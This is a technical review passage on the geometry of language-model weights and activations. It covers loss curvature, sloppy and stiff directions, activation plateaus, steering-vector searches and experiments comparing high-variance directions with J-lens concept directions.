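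The prediction assumes that the parameters vary as widely as possible for a given average performance. The variance along each direction is then T/λ, where T sets the acceptable loss of performance, so each direction contributes the same average loss, T/2.

In neural networks, this means that two copies with equally good scores can have very different weights. They can also behave differently on some inputs, since a score is an average and one copy can do better on one question and worse on another. The parts that vary may still be necessary. Bauer and colleagues make this point about gene networks in fruit flies. Sloppy directions mix many components, so a sloppy network can still fail if it loses a single gene, even after all the other parameters readjust.

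### Removing low-curvature components

Merullo and colleagues tested what low-curvature weight components do by deleting them. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, they used the K-FAC eigenvectors to split two feed-forward weight matrices in each of three layers into components of the form uvᵀ. They kept the highest-curvature components that together held 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

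The model could originally continue 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. After the edit it managed 3.4%, and for famous historical quotations the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
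| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edited model mostly kept its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on rarer ones, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%.

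Earlier research found that the loss is especially sharply curved around memorized examples. This is compatible with memorization depending on weight directions that are sloppy in the averaged spectrum, because a direction can be very stiff for one text and flat for the rest. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 100,000 and zero for the others. Its average curvature is 0.01, a hundredth that of a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage. Deleting it would still destroy the model's memory of that one passage.

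The experiment doesn't show that memorization depends on curvature alone. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting components with small singular values, a method that doesn't use gradients. In the 7B model, this worked about as well as the curvature method, leaving 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations memorized and harming general text prediction by a similar amount. In a 1B model, the curvature method had a clearer advantage on quotations, leaving 28% memorized compared with 40%. The researchers also needed examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

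Together, the deleted components held up to 40% of the estimated curvature in those matrices. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on general text, an increase of 0.18 nats per token in the average loss.

Deleting a component can also change the parameters by a large amount. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (Asante, Chang and Li, 2026) estimates the resulting change in loss as −σg + ½σ²h, where σ is the component's coefficient and g and h are the slope and curvature of the loss along it. Deleting a component with a large coefficient can therefore raise the loss substantially, even if its curvature is so low that it would look sloppy in any spectrum. The paper emphasizes the opposite risk, that deleting the components with the smallest coefficients can remove important ones, because a component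 with a small coefficient can lie in a very sensitive direction.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

Fine-tuning experiments might seem to give the most direct evidence that a few directions control behavior. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) changed only 13 numbers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes those that reach the right answer more likely.

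Each of the 13 trainable numbers shifts weights throughout the model along a direction fixed before training. For each weight matrix, the method takes the two leading singular directions and generates 13 small random matrices that mix them. Each number sets how much of its corresponding mixture to add to every weight matrix.

Training the 13 numbers raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that gain, and 196 numbers achieved 87% of it. The headline result, 91% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, is harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues compare it with a starting score of 76%, but elsewhere list 88.2% for the same model, which would leave a gain of only about three points.

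Results also depended on the type of training and the model. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it scored 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and only 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning with 120. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for example toward longer answers.

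The experiment provides little evidence about how many stiff directions the model has. Morris and colleagues drew the 13 directions at random from a restricted set, without selecting for sensitivity, and training could move the weights any distance along them. If one random draw works, many others probably would too. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost always cross a given plane, but almost never another given line. Similarly, adjusting 13 random combinations of weights will usually reach a solution only if solutions are so plentiful that they form a set with at most about 13 fewer dimensions than the whole space. The result is therefore better evidence that a mathematics benchmark puts few constraints on the weights than that 13 special directions control reasoning.

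Ruscio and Thompson similarly found that further training remained effective when they restricted it to any single group of matrices. If training many different sets of weights can produce the same change in behavior, that change doesn't identify any of them as especially important. The model also still needs the frozen weights, because they contain the arithmetic and language that it uses better after the 13 numbers are trained. Other tasks depend on the frozen weights in different ways.

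## Experiments with larger perturbations of activations

Eigenvalues describe how the output responds to very small changes in activations, but useful interventions make much larger changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations in an early layer of GPT-2 Small are about 56 units long, and that those from unrelated texts are typically about 40 units apart. A direction that is sloppy for small changes could become stiff over such a distance.

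Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, describe a case where a local approximation fails. They reworded multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and tried to predict which rewordings would lead to a wrong answer. They measured how each rewording shifted the activation at the end of the prompt, halfway through the model, and used the gradient to estimate how much this shift would reduce the correct answer's lead over its rivals. Of 2,394 rewordings, 193 led to a wrong answer, but the estimate almost never predicted that the lead would vanish. Rankings based on the estimate placed a rewording that led to a wrong answer as riskier than one that didn't only 68% of the time. Rankings based on the size of the original lead, which require no information about the rewording, did so 87% of the time.

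Part of this error comes from using only one token position, since a rewording also changes activations at other positions. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues changed activations directly and found that adding up gradients along the whole path described the effect better than using the gradient at the start.

### Plateaus around real activations

A more direct test is to push an activation in a chosen direction, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes as the push grows. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this after the first layer of GPT-2 Small, at the last position of ten-token texts. They either added a vector of increasing length or rotated the activation while keeping its length constant.

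When they rotated real activations in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°. A 40° rotation moves an activation by 68% of its length, or about 38 units, which is nearly the distance to another text's activation. When they instead started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

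An activation plateau is the flat region around a real activation. The quadratic formula can't describe a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The comparison with artificial activations also shows that a direction can be sloppy at one point and much less so at another.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushes toward another real activation left the plateau sooner than pushes toward an artificial one. They took this to suggest that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions, because the difference between two real activations should consist of relatively few features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. A push from activation A toward activation B also removes part of A, which has a large effect of its own. When they instead pushed A along the difference between two unrelated activations,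 differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones, averaged over about 2 million tokens. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result.

Both kinds of difference still had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random, which don't reflect how activations normally vary. Showing that a direction is special therefore requires comparing it with random directions that have the covariance of real activations.

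Giglemiani and colleagues tried to build more realistic artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. For each real activation, they chose a new set of SAE directions with the same strengths and similar angles to the strongest one. Pushing toward these artificial activations had almost the same effect as pushing toward real ones. The final activation changed fastest after an average push of 21.7 units, compared with 20.6 toward real activations and 26.2 toward random ones. When used as starting points, however, the artificial activations had less pronounced plateaus than real ones, so matching the strengths and approximate angles of the SAE directions is not enough to reproduce a real activation's plateau.

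### Boundaries between plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) shifted one prompt's activation in a straight line toward another's and measured how far the final activation moved. If the later layers were approximately linear, this distance would grow in proportion to the shift. It nearly did in Qwen2-0.5B when the prompts were "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text ending in "dust". When they were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the distance stayed almost constant, jumped, and then leveled off again. The researchers call the flat areas stable regions and suggest that similar prompts share one.

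Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Models therefore learn stable regions during training. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

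In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. When they held the output of the feed-forward blocks constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, but doing the same with the attention blocks had little effect. A version of the model without normalization layers had almost identical plateaus.

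The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. Since G = JᵀHJ, this suggests that some eigenvalues of G are much larger at the boundary. Researchers normally compute G at real activations, which lie on plateaus, so the resulting spectra don't show the high sensitivity at boundaries that an intervention might cross.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found similar boundaries in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They varied an activation along a circle through two activations and measured how quickly the resulting activation a few layers later changed. Between activations from different texts, this rate typically rose to a peak. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally had no such peak between them.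 Peak height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones in 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through the layers, judging by how much their length grew at each layer. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the layers pull activations into basins. The layers then largely undo a small push, but a larger one can carry the activation into another basin. An eigenvalue at the starting point doesn't measure the distance to the basin's boundary, which determines how large the push must be.

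### Searching for the most effective directions

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search method called MELBO that uses steps of realistic size from the outset. It adds a vector θ of fixed length R to an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, for a single prompt, the method solves

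maximize Σ ‖Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

where Z_t is the later activation at token position t. Nobody has to specify a behavior in advance. Training from different random starting vectors can lead to different solutions, because each run stops at a local optimum.

For most prompts that Mack and Turner tried, some intermediate vector length R produced fluent text with different content. One vector made Qwen-14B-Chat treat ambiguous questions, such as how to tame a cat, as questions about the video game Minecraft. Random vectors of the same length usually did no more than rephrase the normal answer, and so did most of the 32 vectors trained on the same prompt as the Minecraft vector. So even a direction chosen for its large effect on later activations may have little effect on behavior.

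For very short vectors, the best solution is the leading singular vector of the Jacobian between the two layers, which takes much less compute to find. In an informal test on one prompt in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the equivalent eigenvectors had no interesting effect at any length. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reports better results from a more systematic comparison. The singular vectors closely matched MELBO's effect on token scores and did only slightly worse when the model wrote full answers. So directions computed from tiny steps can still be effective over much longer ones.

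Different steering directions can produce the same behavior. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) starts from one MELBO vector and constructs hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors with similar effects. If all 800 worked through a single stiff direction, a typical vector's component along it could be no more than 3.5% of the vector's length. So either the model has one extremely stiff direction for this behavior, or the behavior can be triggered in many ways.

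### The exponent test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether particular directions have a special effect on the response. They raise the perturbation's component along each feature to a power p and model the response as a function of the sum. They estimated p by comparing perturbations along single directions with perturbations along mixtures of two.

They rotated an activation a toward a perpendicular direction d of length 1 without changing its length:

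a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

In the main experiment, they did this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 five-token web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold to half the maximum movement caused by perturbing along the less responsive one.

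Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two perpendicular directions. A mixture takes a share cos φ of the first and sin φ of the second. If the model of the response is right, the mixture's plateau-breaking angle α satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Suppose each of two directions alone breaks the plateau at 30°. An equal mixture of them also breaks it at 30° if p = 2, but at 31.5° if p = 2.3 and 34.1° if p = 3. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45°, where the mixture's component along each direction is just large enough to break the plateau by itself.

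For p = 2, the equation describes an ellipse. Rescaling the axes by the two breaking points turns it into a circle, so nothing distinguishes the two original directions from their mixtures. Across the whole activation space, a quadratic response can single out only its eigenvectors. For p above 2, the curve bulges outward between the two directions, so the plateau extends farther for mixtures. The original directions are then privileged, meaning the output is more sensitive to them than to nearby mixtures.

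Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used contrastive directions, MELBO vectors and the most active directions of an SAE as candidate feature directions. A contrastive direction is the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages. The controls were random directions, the directions of greatest variance (principal components), and averaged differences between randomly paired texts.

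| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The random differences are the most informative control because they vary like real activations but don't represent a shared concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers started at layers 5, 10 and 20, or measured the response by KL divergence. The median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 in all these tests.

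They also checked the method on a small artificial network with known features. It had 1,024 neurons and had to remove noise from 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. The true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and random directions gave about 2. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6. The exponents in language models might therefore be low because the candidate directions match the real features imperfectly.

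This check shows that the method can detect privileged directions, but it is less informative about superposition because it doesn't test whether a space can have more of these directions than dimensions. Each feature in the artificial network has its own input coordinate, so the features are perpendicular in the space where the perturbations take place. Only the hidden layer has fewer dimensions than features. The neurons also use the cube of the tanh function, which suppresses weak signals by design.

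### Other explanations for p above 2

An exponent of 2.3 is close to a quadratic response. If the output is equally sensitive to both directions, an equal mixture of them has to be only about 5% longer, measured by sin α, than a push along one of them to have the same effect.

A quadratic response could produce the same result for a single pair if the two directions moved the later activation in slightly opposing ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.09. In an equal mixture, the movements would partly cancel, so the push would again have to be about 5% longer. The resulting ellipse differs from the curve for p = 2.3 by at most 1%, so a close fit to the curve doesn't rule out a quadratic response. Reversing one of the directions would distinguish the two explanations, because under a quadratic response the movements would then reinforce each other and the fitted p would fall below 2. The mixtures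 in the experiment covered only one combination of signs.

This is unlikely to account for the whole result. It would require contrastive directions to oppose one another systematically, while the random differences showed no such tendency.

Basins could also explain p above 2, even if the model had fewer features than dimensions. A push toward French may lead to a region that contains French text, and a push toward Python to one that contains code. There may be no natural text halfway between those directions, so the activation may have to go farther before it leaves its original basin. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus could reflect general robustness instead of error correction. Ignoring small, irrelevant differences between texts should help a model predict well, whether or not it uses superposition.

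The experiments also tested too few directions to show that a model has more privileged directions than dimensions, because 33 contrastive directions could all be perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim excluded pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more, because making such directions perpendicular would distort them. This left 318 of 528 pairs, but the excluded pairs have the kind of overlap that superposition predicts. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

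### Many privileged directions and a steep spectrum

A direction can be privileged without being very stiff. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive crossed it almost immediately. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. They then gave each pair its own threshold and divided by each direction's own breaking point. This removes the differences in sensitivity from the exponent p, so a pair of directions whose sensitivities differ 70-fold can have the same p as a pair with equal sensitivities.

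To compare the size of the two effects, we can extend the formula to a push spread evenly over 100 equally sensitive, perpendicular features. To have the same effect as a push along one feature, it would have to be 1.35 times as long with p = 2.3, or 2.2 to 2.6 times as long with the exponents from the artificial network. By contrast, the eigenvalues that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small imply that a small step in the sloppiest direction has to be about 7,000 times as long as one in the stiffest to have the same effect. The comparison is rough because the models and step sizes differ, but it suggests that thousands of directions could each be slightly more sensitive than their mixtures while a few dozen account for most of the local sensitivity.

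The important directions can also depend on the input at realistic step sizes. In 37 cases where a rewording had led Qwen3-32B to a wrong answer, Hu and colleagues changed the output of one attention block along the difference between the original and reworded questions. This restored the correct answer in 16 cases. Changes of the same size along differences taken from other questions with the same correct letter worked in only 10 of 148 attempts, and random directions never worked. The 37 cases came from 32 rewordings, 28 of which caused an error in only one of four orders of the answer options.

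## Interventions that separate variance from effect on behavior

To measure how strongly the output responds to a direction, researchers have to trace changes through all the later layers. Finding the directions in which activations vary most takes much less compute, because it only requires recording activations on a sample of text. If those directions also mattered most for behavior, researchers wouldn't need Fisher matrices to identify them. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether they do by changing the high-variance and low-variance parts of activations separately.

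### What principal component analysis measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of activations, subtracts their mean, and computes the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix C. The first eigenvector, or principal component, is the direction in which the activations vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Keeping the top k components gives the k-dimensional linear approximation with the smallest average squared error.

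PCA doesn't take into account how activations affect the later layers. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction that has no effect on the later layers, and 0.1 along a direction with a Fisher eigenvalue of 100. The first direction holds 99.99% of the variance but doesn't affect the output. A typical step of 0.1 along the second changes the output by 0.5 nats, yet PCA ranks it last. Swapping the two sensitivities would not change PCA's ranking.

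Changing an activation along a direction can show how much that direction affects the output, but the result depends on the size of the change. Moving the activation the same distance along two directions compares how sensitive the output is to each. Scrambling or deleting the activation's existing component along each direction makes a larger change in the high-variance direction, so that direction may have more effect even if the output is less sensitive to it.

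### Directions linked to words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, chose directions by their effect on the output instead of their variance. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, mainly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they computed the Jacobian from an activation h to the final activation at the same position and at all later ones, and averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

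J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ gives one row per vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the direction at layer ℓ that on average most increases the score of "spider", either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors, short for Jacobian lens. They find the vectors that best match an activation to list words the model is disposed to output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also use this technique in safety audits.

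Positive and negative effects can cancel in the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ, but not in an averaged G, which contains squared effects. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is 0 but its average squared effect is 1. The J-lens therefore finds directions that consistently affect a word's score, and can miss very stiff ones whose effect depends on the context. Gurnee and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for concepts that the model could talk about in general.

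### Few directions at a time, many in total

The J-space of a layer is the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Despite its name, it isn't a small fixed subspace. The J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the activation space, so together they may span all of it, and in the middle layers they do extend across most of its dimensions.

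The J-space is restrictive because of sparsity, the requirement that only a few J-lens vectors be active at once. If only one vector were allowed at a time, the J-space would be a set of rays, one for each token. Together the rays would span every dimension, but most activations would lie far from any of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, allowing 25 vectors at a time gives about 10⁹² possible combinations.

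To measure how many J-lens vectors are active, Gurnee and colleagues added them to an approximation of the activations until another vector improved it no more than a random direction would. The median number was about 25 between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth, and close to zero in the first third. At that number, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

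Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, to comment on it. They suspect that 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens can describe the same thing (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Later tests support this. As the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few. The active vectors seem to have represented the category rather than the individual words.

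### Splitting a concept in two

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the J-space with everything outside it. To represent a concept without using the J-lens, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to a request to talk about that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which approximated the vector using 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the variance (here, the vector's squared length).

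In the main test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with an item outside its ten most likely answers, for example replacing soccer with rugby. They scaled all changes to the same length.

| What they exchanged | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
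| J-space parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the two concept vectors | 5% |

In the test with the remainder, holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values in every layer reduced the success rate to zero. So even its small effect depended on later layers turning the remainder into J-space content.

The result shows that variance poorly predicts a direction's effect, but it doesn't mean that the J-space part is 12 times as important. That part has 6.5% of the squared length, so it is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, and making the two equally long favors it. Success also requires the new item to cross a threshold, so a modest difference in sensitivity can determine the outcome. J-lens vectors were also bound to do well in a naming task because they are defined as the directions that make the model output certain words.

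A second experiment avoids the last problem, because the model never says the concept it uses. In the question about legs, exchanging "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues ran 90 such prompts using concept vectors averaged over differently worded questions. The J-space part, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, typically held 10–15% of the variance. Exchanging this part produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when the remainder was exchanged. When the J-space coordinates were held fixed, exchanging the remainder succeeded in 6% of cases.

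The advantage was about twofold when the model had to reason with the concept and twelvefold when it only had to name it. The remainder also had a substantial effect, but this effect again depended mostly on the J-space, which suggests that the later layers can derive the J-space part from the remainder when necessary.

The J-space is influential partly because later layers amplify it. In the middle of the model, the next feed-forward block responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Gurnee and colleagues fed each direction into the block by itself, so the response may differ when the direction is part of a complete activation.

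The same change can also affect the answers to many different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the J-lens vectors for number words don't match the model's internal representation of them.

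### What the model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens components from the activation at every token position, over a range of middle layers. In the most severe version, this had very different effects on different tasks:

| Little or no loss | Worse than the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Answering trivia questions freely |
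| Finding an answer in a supplied text | Questions that need an unstated intermediate step |
| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating and summarizing |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets |

The model still wrote fluently and predicted most ordinary text much as before. When its predictions changed, they often became more generic, as if the model no longer used information about the topic or historical setting. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written working can replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to store in the J-space.

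The model performed well on ordinary text partly because the researchers never removed the J-lens vectors of its ten most likely next tokens. They kept these vectors to avoid simply blocking the words the model was about to write. The vectors probably include some of the stiffest directions for predicting the next token, so the experiment is better evidence about the rest of the J-space, which seems to matter little for most next words but a great deal for some kinds of reasoning.

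In a more targeted test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed the question that followed. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The "Spanish" vector was present to a similar extent in both cases. The pattern held across eight passages, so the same direction can be stiff for one task and sloppy for another on the same text. A Fisher matrix computed from ordinary text continuation could easily fail to show the direction's effect on the author question.

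The J-lens also misses some concepts, because it has vectors only for single tokens and many concepts need several. At the start of the range where the J-space is active, some directions learned by a sparse autoencoder were amplified even more than J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that their method captures only part of the relevant structure. If so, the influential part of an activation may hold more than 10% of its variance.

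*J-Space* independently reproduces the readout for the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. A word for spiders ranks first at layers 22 to 24, after which words for legs and claws rank higher. This confirms that the readout works on another model, but it doesn't test the variance share or the effect of splitting concepts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of the findings on an open model for the invited commentary.

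### Scrambling the directions of greatest variance

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda started with variance and then tested its effect on behavior. Guda took the activation at the last token of each prompt and removed its component along the prediction direction, which is the unembedding row of the token the model was about to predict. PCA on what was left gave the leading directions of variance between prompts. A second round of PCA gave the next group, and the remainder had thousands of dimensions.

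The number of leading directions depended more on the prompts than on the model. The participation ratio of the variance averaged about 4 across ten models for short questions with one-word answers, and about 14 for the openings of stories. It didn't grow with model width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. Guda found that adding clutter or rephrasing the questions barely changed the ratio, but including more distinct items raised it substantially. A small number of principal components may therefore only mean that the prompts were similar.

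Averaged over layers, the prediction direction lay 84–87° from the main axes of variance. These angles are no larger than we would expect by chance, because almost any two directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89° from any given axis and about 87° from a given 12-dimensional subspace. The measured angles therefore don't show that, as Guda argues, models keep most of their variation away from the prediction so that it doesn't interfere.

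Guda had ten models with 7 to 120 billion parameters continue 80 story openings while applying a random rotation within a chosen group of activation directions, about 70% of the way through the layers. The rotation was the same for every token and changed the direction of the affected part of the activation but not its length. The table gives the average position of the first changed token, counting the first generated token as 0 and excluding unchanged outputs. The last column gives the share of outputs that became a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story.

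| Scrambled directions | First changed token | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 leading directions | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| Next 16 | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Next 33–51 | 6.52 | 6.5% |
| 12 random directions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

Scrambling the leading directions changed 64% of outputs at the first token. In one example, Llama 8B received the first sentence of a story about a spacecraft, which it normally continued. With the leading directions scrambled, it commented on the lack of context and then offered to continue. With the next 16 directions scrambled, it wrote the same first 31 tokens as it normally did, then chose different details.

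The leading directions can change the prediction even though they are perpendicular to the prediction direction. A push along one of them can raise another token's score above that of the most likely token. The remaining layers can also turn the push toward the prediction direction.

The random directions are a weak control, as Guda acknowledges. On average, 12 random directions account for only 0.3% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional activation. The leading directions probably account for far more, so scrambling them also moves the activation farther. The comparison shows that the content of the leading directions matters, but not that the output is more sensitive to them per unit of length. Guda also tested only one depth. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, scrambling the next 16 directions changed the first token more often than scrambling the leading ones.

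### Low variance between prompts, high variance over time

A different experiment by Guda seems to reverse the ranking. Guda disturbed each part of the activation only once, about an eighth of the way through the layers. Scrambling the low-variance remainder changed the next-token prediction by 2.8 nats on average, 50 to 1,000 times as much as disturbing either of the two leading groups.

The remainder has thousands of dimensions, so many small effects can add up. The later layers also reversed much of the change to the leading directions. Guda rotated that part of the activation by about 100°, but in the seven models without separate expert networks, it was within 2° of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer. This fits the tendency of later layers to pull activations back into basins. An important direction can therefore look sloppy when it is disturbed only once, in an early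 layer.

The remainder varied little between prompts, but changes from one generated token to the next accounted for 18% to 70% of its squared length, depending on the model. When Guda replaced it with its value from the previous token, all ten models diverged from their original output by the second token. Scrambling the directions in which it varied over time led to incoherent output in 92.3% of cases, compared with about 9% or less for each of the other groups. PCA had placed these directions in the low-variance remainder because it was fitted to only one activation per prompt. If it had been fitted to activations from successive tokens, it would have ranked at least some of them much higher.

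### Equal pushes and natural variation

In Anthropic's experiments, the most effective part of a concept held little of its variance, while in Guda's, the directions with the most variance had the most immediate effect. Both can be true even within a single model, because a direction along which activations vary a lot can have little effect per unit of length and still have a large effect over its natural range, as the theory section showed. Gurnee and colleagues gave their changes equal lengths in the naming experiment, which tested something close to the eigenvalues of G. Because Guda's rotations kept the natural size of each part, they tested something closer to the eigenvalues of CG.

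The studies also measured different things. Anthropic's experiments tested whether a model named or used a particular concept, while Guda's tested when a story changed and whether it remained a story. The two kinds of direction could overlap, because J-lens vectors extend across most of the space, including Guda's leading directions. To compare them properly, researchers would have to test both kinds in the same model, with changes of equal size and of natural size, and measure the same behavior.

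### Concept directions and the unembedding matrix

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report that concept directions avoid high-variance axes. They studied 27 simple concepts, such as male versus female or country versus capital, in 17 models. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words, then measured how the resulting direction was distributed over the main axes of the unembedding matrix.

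On average, the axes needed to account for half of a concept direction's squared length held 93% of the matrix's variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. Directions from sparse autoencoders and trained classifiers, which involve no subtraction, also favored the low-variance axes. This suggests that the pattern doesn't come only from subtracting paired words, which could produce it by canceling what the words have in common. By the half-length measure, however, the pattern was absent in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE-1B-7B.

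Acharya and colleagues measure variance across the rows of the unembedding matrix, not across activations. A step along a high-variance axis of this matrix changes token scores a lot, averaged over the whole vocabulary. These axes are therefore closer to stiff directions at the output than to principal components of activations. The match is imperfect because Fisher information gives more weight to likely tokens and ignores changes that raise all scores equally, which the variance measure includes. The finding suggests that the model's internal directions for these concepts have less immediate effect on token scores than random directions do. It doesn't show that PCA on activations would miss them, although Acharya and colleagues warn against relying on top principal components.

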